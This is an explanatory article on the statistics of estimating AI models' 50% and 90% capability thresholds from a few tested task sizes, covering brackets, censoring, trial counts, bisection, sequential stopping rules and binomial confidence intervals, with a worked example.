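# Estimating and reporting an AI model's 50% and 90% capability thresholds from a few tested task sizes

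## Capability thresholds and what a grid of tested sizes can show

A capability threshold is the largest task size that an AI model completes at a chosen success rate. Evaluators use thresholds because an average score over a mixed set of tasks hides how performance changes with task size. Performance usually falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model that completes a 4-step procedure every time may almost never complete one with 64 steps. Finding the exact threshold would mean testing every size in between, which is expensive, so evaluators often test a few sizes and infer from the results where the threshold must lie.

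Suppose an evaluator gives a model tasks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, with 40 independent trials at each size, and gets these results:

| Steps | Correct, out of 40 | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 100% |
| 8 | 38 | 95% |
| 16 | 30 | 75% |
| 32 | 12 | 30% |
| 64 | 1 | 2.5% |

The table suggests that this model's success rate drops below 90% somewhere between 8 and 16 steps, and below 50% somewhere between 16 and 32. That reading is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about sizes that nobody tested, and the results of 40 trials are partly due to chance.

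### Terms

*Task size* is the number researchers increase to make a task longer or harder. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured it in tokens of context (short pieces of text), with prompts of roughly 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) counted steps, where each step meant looking up a number and adding it to a running total. The research non-profit METR uses the time a skilled human needs for the task, and calls the resulting threshold a time horizon.

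The *success curve* gives the model's success rate at each task size, averaged over *instances* (distinct tasks) and *attempts* (runs of the model on an instance). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as $p(t) = E[Y \mid T = t]$, where $T$ is the size of a task drawn at random from a population of tasks, and $Y$ is 1 if the model succeeds on an attempt at that task and 0 if it fails.

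Because of this averaging, different patterns of success and failure can produce a rate near 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the example above, the 40 trials at each size are single attempts at 40 different instances.

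The *50% threshold* is the largest size up to which the success rate is at least 50%, and the *90% threshold* is the largest size up to which it is at least 90%. For any level $q$,

$$T_q = \max\{\,n : p(m) \ge q \text{ for every size } m \le n\,\}.$$

Published definitions differ slightly. Sinha and colleagues define the threshold as the first step at which average accuracy drops below the chosen rate, which is one step past $T_q$. Nguyen and Fithian define it as $p^{-1}(q)$, the inverse of the curve, which works when size is continuous and the curve is strictly decreasing.

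The *grid* is the set of sizes the evaluator tested, here 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The *bracket* is the pair of neighbouring grid sizes between which the observed success rate crosses the target. The bracket is "at least 16, below 32" for the 50% threshold and "at least 8, below 16" for the 90% threshold. Verma recommends stating crossings this way. If a model scores above the target at 8,000 tokens and below it at 16,000, the evidence does not support a figure of 10,000 or 12,000 until somebody tests lengths in between or has a good argument for *interpolation*, which means assuming a shape for the curve to pick one value inside the bracket.

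### Grid uncertainty and sampling uncertainty

The 50% bracket leaves sixteen candidates for the threshold, every whole number from 16 to 31. This is grid uncertainty, which more trials at the same five sizes cannot reduce. With 4,000 trials per size instead of 40, the standard error of the success rate at size 16 would shrink from about 7 percentage points to under 1, but all sixteen candidates would remain. A test at 24 steps would remove about half of them.

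Sampling uncertainty concerns the observed rates themselves. The model got 38 out of 40 right at size 8, but 95% is only an estimate of its true rate there. A model with a true rate of 88%, which falls short of the 90% level, gets 38 or more right about once in eight such tests. So the lower end of the 90% bracket is shaky. The lower end of the 50% bracket is much firmer, since a model with a true rate of 50% at size 16 would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 tests. More trials are the only cure for this kind of doubt. (New sizes bring new trials with them, and a method that pools neighbouring sizes can profit from those, but the profit comes from the trials.)

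Two studies of counting come close to isolating sampling uncertainty, because their grids have no gaps near the threshold. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed vision-language models pictures with every number of dots from 1 to 10 and asked how many there were. It put the 80% threshold for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 7 dots, and it also tested 8, so there was no size in between left to test. Yet the 95% interval, found by recomputing the threshold on random resamples of the images, runs from 4 to 9.

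Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 language models at every length in ascending order. They asked each model once per length to count the identical items in a string, and located the length up to which it gave the exact count more often than not. When they repeated the scan around that length in nine models, the result varied with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6%, and they warn that a single scan can differ from the others by 20% to 30%.

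Verma's long-context test, which is nearly the reverse case, required Qwen3-8B to follow a variable through six updates within a long prompt. The model was right in 30 of 30 trials at about 2,000 tokens and in 9 of 30 at about 16,000. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, so accuracy almost certainly fell below 50% somewhere between those lengths, but the bracket is about 14,000 tokens wide.

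The procedure for computing a 95% confidence interval guarantees that, if an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. A bracket taken straight from the counts has no such guarantee, so it should not be read as a confidence interval.

A model whose true success rate is exactly 90% at size 8 and much lower at size 16 has a 90% threshold of at least 8 and below 16. In 40 trials at size 8, it gets 36 or more right about 63% of the time, and the evaluator reports the correct bracket. The other 37% of the time, it gets 35 or fewer right, and the evaluator wrongly reports "at least 4, below 8". Extra trials hardly help for this model, because a true rate of exactly 90% will produce observed rates below 90% nearly half the time however many trials there are. For a model with a true rate of 97% at size 8 and 60% at size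 16, the same method gives the correct bracket about 99% of the time. The reliability of a plain bracket therefore depends on the success curve, which the evaluator does not know.

A *confidence bracket* is a pair of tested sizes that contains the threshold with a stated confidence, allowing for sampling error. It is often wider than the bracket from the raw counts.

### Thresholds off the grid, and sizes between its points

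Sometimes the observed rate never crosses the level. If the model in the example had got 37 or more right at every size up to 64, its 90% threshold would be "at least 64", with no upper bound. If it had got only 34 right at size 4, its 90% threshold would be "below 4". Statisticians call such a threshold *censored* because the data show only that it is at or above the largest tested size, or below the smallest. One threshold can be censored while another is not. For example, a weaker model with 34, 30, 22, 9 and 0 correct has a 90% threshold below 4 and a 50% threshold of at least 16 but below 32.

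Censoring at the top is common when the models are strong. In Verma's test, the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B made no errors at any tested length, so Verma reports "at least 28k" for both. Jia and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still scored at or near 80% at 60 dots, the top of the original range. They made 30 more pictures, with up to 200 dots, and put the 80% threshold at 150 dots for both models. The original test could not have shown whether the two models' thresholds were close.

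Any statement about untested sizes also needs an assumption about the success curve, usually that it is *monotone*, meaning it never rises as size grows. If so, the true success rate at every size below 16 is at least as high as the rate at 16, and the true rate at every size above 32 is no higher than the rate at 32.

Without the assumption, the upper end of the bracket still holds, but the lower end may not. A true rate below 50% at size 32 is enough to put the 50% threshold below 32, because the definition requires every size up to the threshold to reach that level. But suppose the model succeeded at only 40% of 12-step tasks. Its 50% threshold would then be below 12, and an evaluator who had tested 8 and 16 but nothing in between, and found both comfortably above 50%, could not tell. "At least 64" can be wrong for the same reason, since it covers every untested size below 64.

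Nguyen and Fithian assume a strictly falling curve, which is slightly more than a bracket needs. Jia and colleagues build the assumption into their estimate by fitting a curve that cannot rise. The assumption is about the true curve, so observed counts can still go up a little from one size to the next by chance. Real curves do sometimes rise, which violates the assumption.

### Why evaluators quote two levels

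The 50% threshold takes the fewest trials to locate. Many success curves are roughly S-shaped, flat near 100% and zero and steep in the middle. An error of a few percentage points in the measured success rate shifts the estimated threshold only slightly where the curve is steep, but shifts it further near 90%, where the curve is flatter. For a logistic curve (the standard S-shape in statistics), locating the 90% threshold as precisely as the 50% threshold takes about 2.8 times as many trials, if all trials are run at the threshold being estimated.

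Faulty tasks also make a 90% threshold harder to estimate. Suppose one instance in twenty has a wrong answer key, so that the model cannot score on it. A model that succeeds on 94% of sound tasks would then score about 89% and appear to miss the 90% level, whereas its 50% threshold would barely move. The problem gets worse at higher levels. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) says that success levels of 95% and above require very large task sets with almost no labelling errors.

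A 90% threshold is useful because someone who relies on the model usually needs a success rate closer to 90% than to 50%. A piece in Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says that 50% success can be very valuable when a human checks the work before use, but is a "disaster" when the output goes straight to a customer. The piece puts the requirement for unsupervised commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, which suggests that even a 90% threshold overstates what the model can do for some purposes. The difference between 50% and 90% matters more when a job consists of several tasks. If there are five tasks and the model's successes are independent, a 90% rate on each gives a 59% chance of finishing the job, and a 50% rate gives 3%.

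The 50% and 90% thresholds can be far apart, but a coarse grid can also fail to separate them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents on tasks extended to successively longer horizons. On its embodied tasks, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 0.926 at the shortest horizon to 0.407 at the next, so these two horizons bracket both thresholds. The 90% threshold may instead lie below the shortest horizon, because the standard deviation over three runs there was 0.064.

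### What a threshold belongs to

A model's threshold depends on the prompt, token budget, scoring rule and population of tasks as well as on the model, and changing any of these can change the threshold substantially.

Changing the prompt can change a model's threshold even on a trivial task. Dai and Fan found that one frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) separated them. The order of the models was more stable than their thresholds. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of the threshold, and the sequence format accounted for 6%.

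The token budget is the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on a standard set of school mathematics problems and got an accuracy of 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, keeping everything else the same. A fixed limit can seriously distort a threshold estimate because larger tasks tend to need longer answers, so accuracy can fall as tasks get larger for reasons that have little to do with ability.

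The scoring method also affects measured accuracy. Verma scored one fixed set of answers to those problems using three different rules for picking out the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

A threshold also depends on the population of tasks. At 28,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B was right in all 30 trials when it only had to find planted strings in the prompt, but in only 10 of 30 when it had to track the variable, so a 50% threshold in tokens must be reported with the task it applies to. Even within one kind of task, the evaluator has to decide whether the result is about the particular instances tested or about all the similar instances that might have come up. ExecutiveGov, summarising a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across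 the broader population of similar questions.

The difference matters most when instances are few and varied. In a research note, METR (2026) estimates that the mix of task types that happens to occur at a given length often shifts a time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. In the worked example, a computer program could generate new instances at will, so the 40 at each size could be a random sample of everything it can produce. The thresholds would then describe that program's tasks, and any claim about other 16-step work would need separate evidence.

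## Choosing the sizes and the number of trials

### Spacing the sizes

Test sizes usually grow by a constant ratio, as in 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, mainly because the evaluator rarely knows in advance even roughly where the threshold lies. The time humans need for METR's tasks, for example, varies by a factor of about 10,000. Five evenly spaced sizes between 4 and 64 would be 4, 19, 34, 49 and 64. A threshold between the first two would be uncertain by a factor of nearly five, and one between the last two by a factor of only 1.3. With a constant ratio, this factor is the same across the range.

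That ratio also fixes the narrowest bracket the grid can give. If each size is $r$ times the one before, the upper end of the bracket is $r$ times the lower end, so a doubling grid leaves a factor of 2. Covering the range from $a$ to $b$ takes

$$1 + \frac{\log(b/a)}{\log r}$$

sizes, rounded up. Going from 4 to 64 by doubling takes five sizes. Cutting the ratio to $\sqrt{2}$ takes nine (after rounding, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 23, 32, 45 and 64). A doubling grid over METR's whole range would need only 15.

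Dai and Fan use a roughly geometric schedule to check which model an online service is really running. They test every length up to 60, every second length up to 200, every fifth up to 400 and every tenth up to 800. This takes 210 tests instead of 800. Above 60, the gap between neighbouring lengths stays between 1% and about 3% of the length.

The more steeply the success curve falls, the finer the grid should be. In the models that Dai and Fan rescanned, counting accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of one tenth of the threshold length. A doubling grid would usually miss a fall that steep, and the evaluator would see near-perfect scores followed by near-zero ones. In the worked example, success falls more gradually, from 95% at size 8 to 30% at size 32, and the grid includes one size on the slope.

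The smallest size should be one that the model almost always completes, and the largest should be one that it almost always fails. Otherwise, the threshold may be censored.

### Trials at each size

The number of trials depends on the level. Suppose the model gets all $n$ trials right at some size. The 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit, a standard exact limit for a success rate, is then the true rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of just 2.5%, which is $0.025^{1/n}$. For this limit to exceed a level $q$, the evaluator needs

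$$q^n < 0.025, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln q}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ the right-hand side is 5.3, so six trials are enough. For $q = 0.9$ it is 35.01, so 36 trials are needed. For $q = 0.99$ it is 367.04, so 368 are needed.

Showing that a model falls short of a high success rate takes far fewer trials than showing that it reaches one. Two failures in two trials put the upper limit on its success rate at 84%, which is below 90%, and one failure in one trial puts it at 97.5%, which is below 99%. An evaluator can therefore often establish the upper end of a 90% bracket with a few trials and still need hundreds for the lower end.

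These minimum numbers assume a perfect score, which even a good model may not get. With 40 trials, a model must get all 40 right to be certified at 90%, because the lower limit for 39 out of 40 is about 87%. A model with a true success rate of 95% gets all 40 right with probability $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, so the evaluator would fail to certify it in about seven tests out of eight.

More trials help because they leave room for some failures. With 240 trials, a model can fail 14 times and still have a lower limit above 90%, and a model with a 95% success rate has a 78% chance of failing no more than 14 times. With 243 trials, it can fail 15 times, and the chance rises to 84%. So it takes roughly 240 trials to reach 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of certifying such a model as above 90%. The next table gives the same calculation for three levels, using a model that fails half as often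 as each level allows.

| Level to certify | Fewest trials, all correct | True rate of the model | Trials for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 75% | 30 |
| 90% | 36 | 95% | 240 |
| 99% | 368 | 99.5% | 2,500 |

The 40 trials per size in the worked example are reasonable for the 50% threshold but far too few for the 90% threshold. A score of 27 out of 40 is enough to certify a 50% success rate, and a model with a true rate of 75% scores at least that high about 90% of the time. Even running all 200 trials at size 8 would certify a 90% success rate only 70% of the time for a model with a true rate of 95%.

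One of the main authors of METR's time-horizon paper has estimated what a 99% time horizon would take: about 300 highly diverse tasks in each bucket of task lengths. That is close to the least number of all-correct trials under a slightly weaker standard, since a one-sided 95% limit clears 99% after 299 perfect trials. It looks more like a minimum than a comfortable sample, because a model with a true rate of 99.5% would get 300 out of 300 only 22% of the time. (A curve fitted to all the buckets at once would borrow some strength from neighbouring ones, at the price of an assumption about its shape.)

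According to the same author, measuring a 99% horizon also has two requirements that extra trials cannot meet. The tasks have to be diverse and realistic enough to include the kinds the model would fail in real use. Faulty tasks, already a problem at the 90% level, have to make up far less than 1% of the set, or every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

### Narrowing the bracket by bisection

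Once the first results show a bracket, the evaluator can narrow it efficiently by bisection, which means testing the middle of the bracket, keeping the half that contains the crossing and repeating. If the bracket is "at least 16, below 32", the first new size is 24. The next is 28 if the model passes at 24, or 20 if it fails. Each new size halves the bracket, so four sizes narrow it to two neighbouring whole numbers. Testing every size from 17 to 31 would take fifteen.

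This count assumes that every test gives the right answer. That is a fair assumption far from the threshold, but bisection moves towards the threshold, where the success rate is close to 50%. Suppose that the rate in the worked example falls in a straight line from 75% at size 16 to 30% at size 32, or about 2.8 points per step. The true rate at size 24 is then 52.5%. With 40 trials, the observed rate there would be below 50% about a third of the time, and the search would go into the wrong half and never test a size above 24 again. The error in the estimate would be small in this case, since the search would probably end only a step or two below the true threshold. But the reported bracket would be one step wide, which suggests far more certainty than the data support.

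Avoiding such mistakes takes many trials. To tell a true rate of 55% from 50%, the evaluator needs a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which requires about 380 trials ($1.96^2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 / 0.05^2$). Even then, the confidence interval will lie entirely above 50% only about half the time, and 80% power takes about 800 trials. On the straight line above, three neighbouring sizes lie within 5 points of 50%, so separating them would take more trials than the whole original experiment.

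It makes sense to stop bisecting when the remaining sizes have success rates too close to the target level for the available trials to distinguish from it. With 40 trials per size, a result shows whether the true rate is above or below 50% only if at least 27 or at most 13 are correct. On the same straight line, sizes from about 20 to 30 have true rates between 35% and 65%, so most tests there would be inconclusive. Thresholds on steep curves are much easier to refine. If accuracy falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero within a few steps, almost every size tested during bisection gives a clear result, and six trials at each may be enough.

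Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, treat this as a general mathematical problem. They do not ask for the exact crossing, because the success rates at, say, 10,000 and 10,001 may be almost identical. They ask for some place where the rate is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target $\tau$. The number of trials needed then grows with

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log n,$$

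where $n$ is the number of candidate sizes. Having many candidates costs little, because $n$ enters only through its logarithm, but halving the tolerance quadruples the cost.

The simplest method considered is bisection with repeated trials, which divides the permitted risk of error equally among the steps. If the total risk is 5% over four steps, each step is allowed a 1.25% risk. If the evaluator accepts any size with a success rate within 10 points of 50%, each step takes about 120 trials, or 480 in all. Accepting only sizes within 5 points takes about 500 trials per step, or 2,000 in all.

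Gretta and Price also give a method that keeps a probability for every possible position of the crossing and updates it after each trial, so later trials can correct an early mistake. With a billion candidates, it needed 2.3 times fewer trials than repeated bisection. They report an advantage with about a thousand candidates or more, so plain bisection is a reasonable choice for the sixteen in the worked example.

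*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) shows how to report such a search honestly. It studies attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier tokens in its context, and examines how many of the most heavily weighted tokens a model must keep for its prediction error to stay within a tolerance, such as 5% above normal. The criterion is a limit on average error, whereas a capability threshold uses a success rate. The direction is also reversed, since larger sizes pass and smaller ones fail.

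When they varied the length of the context, they first tested every power of two up to that length to find the largest failing size and the smallest passing size. They bisected the gap until the two were consecutive whole numbers, then tested every size within three of the result. For Llama-3-8B with 2,048 tokens of one text collection, the search ended at 57 tokens. Testing only powers of two would have shown that the result was above 32 and at most 64.

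Mudarisov and colleagues do not claim that 57 is the smallest size that would pass, because error can rise as well as fall as the number of tokens grows. A smaller untested size might also pass, and they describe such sizes as unresolved. Their confidence intervals also cover only the sizes tested. An evaluator who bisects a success curve without assuming that it is monotone can likewise draw conclusions only about the sizes tested.

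### Up-and-down testing

Up-and-down testing changes the task size after every trial, whereas bisection runs a batch of trials before each change. Minard (2020), in *4525 Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method*, says that the method began as a way of testing explosives and is now especially common in research on anaesthetics. In that research, if a dose works, the next patient gets a dose one level lower, and if it fails, one level higher. Researchers in psychophysics, who study, for example, the faintest sound a listener can hear, call the same procedure a staircase. For an AI model, the next task would be larger after a success and smaller after a failure.

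The up-and-down rule concentrates trials around the 50% threshold, because steps up and steps down are equally likely only there. If the true rates in the worked example equal the observed ones, about 77% of up-and-down trials would fall at size 16 or 32 in the long run, compared with 40% in the fixed design. As a result, small samples are common. For example, the software package described by Gan, Yang and Mei (2019) in *Estimate ED50 and Its Confidence Interval* includes data from two real experiments, of 36 and 38 trials.

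The same concentration makes the method poor at finding the 90% threshold. In the example, only about one trial in ten would fall at size 8, so any estimate of the 90% threshold would depend heavily on results from the middle of the curve. *A Monte Carlo simulation study comparing the up and down* (Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues, 2023) compared the up-and-down method with two alternatives, using thousands of simulated trials on three known dose-response curves with 25 doses each. The up-and-down method underestimated the doses that work for 90% and 95% of patients. A dose that is too low corresponds to a task that is too large, so the same error in an AI evaluation would overstate the model's 90% threshold.

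A modified rule, the biased coin, moves the trials towards the 90% threshold. After a failure the next trial is always easier, but after a success it is harder only with probability $b$ and otherwise stays the same size. At a true success rate $p$, harder and easier steps are equally likely when $pb = 1-p$. For $p = 0.9$, this gives $b = 1/9$, or about 11%. A study of the sedative propofol, *Determination of the 90% effective dose of propofol*, used this rule, drawing a random number from 1 to 9 after each success. On the worked example's grid, the biased coin would put about half the trials at size 8.

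However, its results depend on the starting dose. In simulations by Fils and colleagues, it came close to the 90% and 95% doses when it started below them and overestimated them when it started above. For some high starting doses, 50% to 90% of the simulations gave no estimate of the 95% dose. Fils and colleagues prefer a third design, continual reassessment, which fits a model to all the results so far and chooses the next dose nearest the target. It needed 20 to 50 observations on average for the 95% dose, compared with 100 for the biased coin and 90 for up-and-down testing. Continual reassessment needs a rough starting model of the curve. None of the three designs found the true 95% dose when the curve was shallow.

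In their pure form, these designs can also be slow for AI evaluation, because each trial has to wait for the one before it and a single long agent task can take hours. Evaluators usually run many trials in parallel, so a few successive batches are often more convenient, even if they use more trials.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed budget first has to decide how to divide it among sizes. If cost is proportional to the number of steps, the 40 trials at size 64 use more than half of the worked example's budget, yet they give almost no information about a threshold below 32. The evaluator could not have known that at the start, which is a good reason to begin with a small pilot.

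For example, six trials at each of the five sizes would use 30 of the 200. If the success rate seemed to cross 50% between sizes 16 and 32, the evaluator could run 40 new trials at each of those two sizes and the remaining 90 at size 24. Ninety trials give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, enough to place the 50% threshold above or below 24 unless the success rate there is between about 40% and 60%. Two hundred trials are too few to estimate both thresholds well, so an evaluator who cares about the 90% threshold should run most of them at one or two sizes just below where it seems to lie.

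The trials at each size then have to be divided between instances and attempts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of an average score over $N$ instances with $R$ attempts each as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one instance to another, and $\mu_w$ measures how much its results vary between attempts on the same instance. More attempts shrink only the second term, but more instances shrink both. If instances cost nothing, the best plan is one attempt at each of as many instances as possible, as in the worked example.

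One study tested 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, so repeated attempts added little information. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. At the median correlation measured, 40 trials on eight instances, with five attempts each, would give only about as much information as ten independent trials.

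Repeated attempts make more sense when instances are expensive, as they are when a skilled human has to complete each task to establish its length. If a new instance costs $c_p$ and an attempt costs $c_g$, the best number of attempts per instance is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}.$$

With the values Zhou and colleagues measured, this comes to about five attempts per instance when an instance costs 100 times as much as an attempt. They measured these values on one programming benchmark, with settings that kept the randomness of the answers fairly low, and they warn that repetition would help more on a set with more problems of medium difficulty. That may well apply near a 50% threshold. If a program generates tasks of about equal difficulty, the model may have roughly a 50% chance on every one, and a repeat is then worth nearly as much as a new instance.

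*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets similar priorities for a set of multiple-choice questions. Differences among questions made up about 80% of the variance, so its plan adds questions first and varies the wording of the prompt only once the questions run out. A more refined allocation can also greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) compared their way of allocating 1,100 outputs per model with uniform random sampling on a programming benchmark. Their intervals were narrower in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

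New instances also have to be independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that many benchmarks draw groups of problems from one source, such as a template or a code repository. If each source supplies $m$ problems and their results have correlation $\rho$, the variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent problems.

Putting several problems in one prompt can also reduce the effective number of trials. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) typically tested about 100 problems at each length, ten to a prompt. On one algebra task, the variance in accuracy between prompts was up to 5.9 times what would be expected from independent trials, so at worst 100 problems carried about as much information as 17 independent ones. On simpler tasks such as addition, the factor was at most 1.9. Putting one problem in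 each prompt avoids this loss.

### Fixing the stopping rule

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (a 2026 paper) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only if the number of trials is chosen beforehand. The guarantee no longer holds if testers watch the results come in and stop as soon as the confidence limit passes the level.

Suppose a model's true success rate is just below 50%, so certifying it at the 50% level would be a mistake. If the evaluator runs 40 trials and checks the result once at the end, the chance of that mistake is 1.9%. If the evaluator checks after every trial and stops as soon as the model passes, the chance rises to 7.7%, even though the limit used at each check carries a risk of at most 2.5%. Dai and Fan stop each scan once the counting boundary is clear, and they also found in simulations that this made their intervals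 somewhat less reliable.

The evaluator can still stop early if they write the rule down first and use a method built for it. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each number of trials, that all hold at once, so the evaluator can check the results as often as they like. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a rule, which stops when the whole interval lies on one side of a limit. This suits a threshold test well because it uses few trials on sizes where the answer is obvious.

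Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less suitable. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way. In nine test settings, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned trials while changing the average score by only 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. It requires trials in random order and is more conservative when success is very rare. But it cut the smallest share of trials where success rates were in the middle of the range, which is where a 50% threshold lies. It would also keep testing a size with a 75% success rate long after it was clear that the rate was above 50%.

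One kind of early stopping needs no special method. If the plan is 40 trials to certify 90%, a single failure rules out certification, so the evaluator can stop there without raising the risk of a false certification. A model with a true success rate of 80% would first fail on about the fifth trial, on average. Stopping this early leaves a poor estimate of the success rate at that size, so it is useful mainly for screening sizes quickly.

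Before the first trial, the evaluator should write down the starting grid, the number of trials at each size, the rule for choosing new sizes during refinement, and the maximum number of sizes to add. Otherwise, it is easy to keep adding sizes until the bracket looks good.

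## From success counts to a bracket with stated confidence

After the trials, the evaluator has a success count for each task size. To get a confidence bracket, the evaluator puts an interval around the success rate at each size, then checks the sizes in order, noting where the rate is clearly above or below the 50% or 90% level.

### Intervals for one success rate

The simplest interval uses the normal approximation. If a model gets $s$ of $n$ independent trials right, its observed rate is $\hat p = s/n$, and the 95% interval is

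$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error, which is 6.8 percentage points for the score of 30 out of 40 at size 16, so the interval runs from 62% to 88%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended printing this standard error beside every test score. The advice assumes that the test has many questions. Miller's examples have between 164 and nearly 10,000, and a calculation in the paper suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

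With 40 trials, the formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a model gets 40 out of 40, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%, just as it would be after 3 out of 3. If a model gets 38 out of 40, the interval runs from 88% to 102%. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much that rate might vary, so when a model happens to make few mistakes, the estimate is too low.

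This can easily produce a wrong threshold. A score of 39 out of 40 gives a lower limit of 93%, so the evaluator would conclude that the model's true success rate is above 90%. But a model whose true rate is just under 90% gets 39 or 40 successes about 8% of the time, more than three times the 2.5% error rate intended for each end of a 95% interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals fail on small tests. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, also fell short of 95%. On a real test with 20 tool-use questions, some models' normal intervals had zero width or extended outside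 the range from 0 to 1.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions. They decline to name a number of questions below which it fails. They consider three better intervals, which they argue are just as easy to compute and perform no worse on large tests.

The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but drops the standard error based on the observed rate. It contains every candidate rate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate:

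$$|\hat p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

Solving this for $\theta$ gives a quadratic equation, whose two roots are the ends of the interval. After a perfect score, the lower end is $n/(n + 1.96^2)$, or 91.2% for 40 trials, so the interval no longer has zero width.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the exact binomial probabilities of the counts. Its lower limit is the true rate at which the probability of scoring $s$ or more is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of scoring $s$ or less is 2.5%. For example, a model with a true rate of 83.1% gets 38 or more out of 40 in 2.5% of tests, so 83.1% is the lower limit for a score of 38. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true rate and the number of trials.

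The *Bayesian beta interval* assumes, before any tests, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $s$ successes and $n-s$ failures, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many readers wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

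Here are all four intervals for the worked example, in per cent:

| Steps | Correct, out of 40 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 100 to 100 | 91.2 to 100 | 91.2 to 100 | 91.4 to 99.9 |
| 8 | 38 | 88.2 to 101.8 | 83.5 to 98.6 | 83.1 to 99.4 | 83.5 to 98.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 61.6 to 88.4 | 59.8 to 85.8 | 58.8 to 87.3 | 59.7 to 85.8 |
| 32 | 12 | 15.8 to 44.2 | 18.1 to 45.4 | 16.6 to 46.5 | 18.1 to 45.5 |
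| 64 | 1 | −2.3 to 7.3 | 0.4 to 12.9 | 0.1 to 13.2 | 0.6 to 12.9 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and regard Clopper–Pearson as too wide in practice. Their advice is sensible for reporting a single accuracy figure, but their simulations average over true rates across the whole range, and a threshold test needs protection at one particular rate, the level itself. With 40 trials, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both fall entirely below 90% at a score of 32. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% scores 32 or lower 4.2% of the time, which exceeds the 2.5% allowance. The Clopper–Pearson interval falls below 90% only at a score of 31 or lower, which happens 1.5% of the time for the same model.

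For 40 trials at the 50% level, all three intervals give the cut-offs of 27 and 13 correct used in the previous section. The rest of this section uses Clopper–Pearson limits because the proof below depends on their guarantee.

### Working through the sizes

The evaluator now compares the interval at each size with the chosen level and labels the size "above" if the whole interval lies above the level, "below" if the whole interval lies below it, and "unclear" otherwise.

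| Steps | 95% interval | Compared with 50% | Compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 to 100% | above | above |
| 8 | 83 to 99% | above | unclear |
| 16 | 59 to 87% | above | below |
| 32 | 17 to 47% | below | below |
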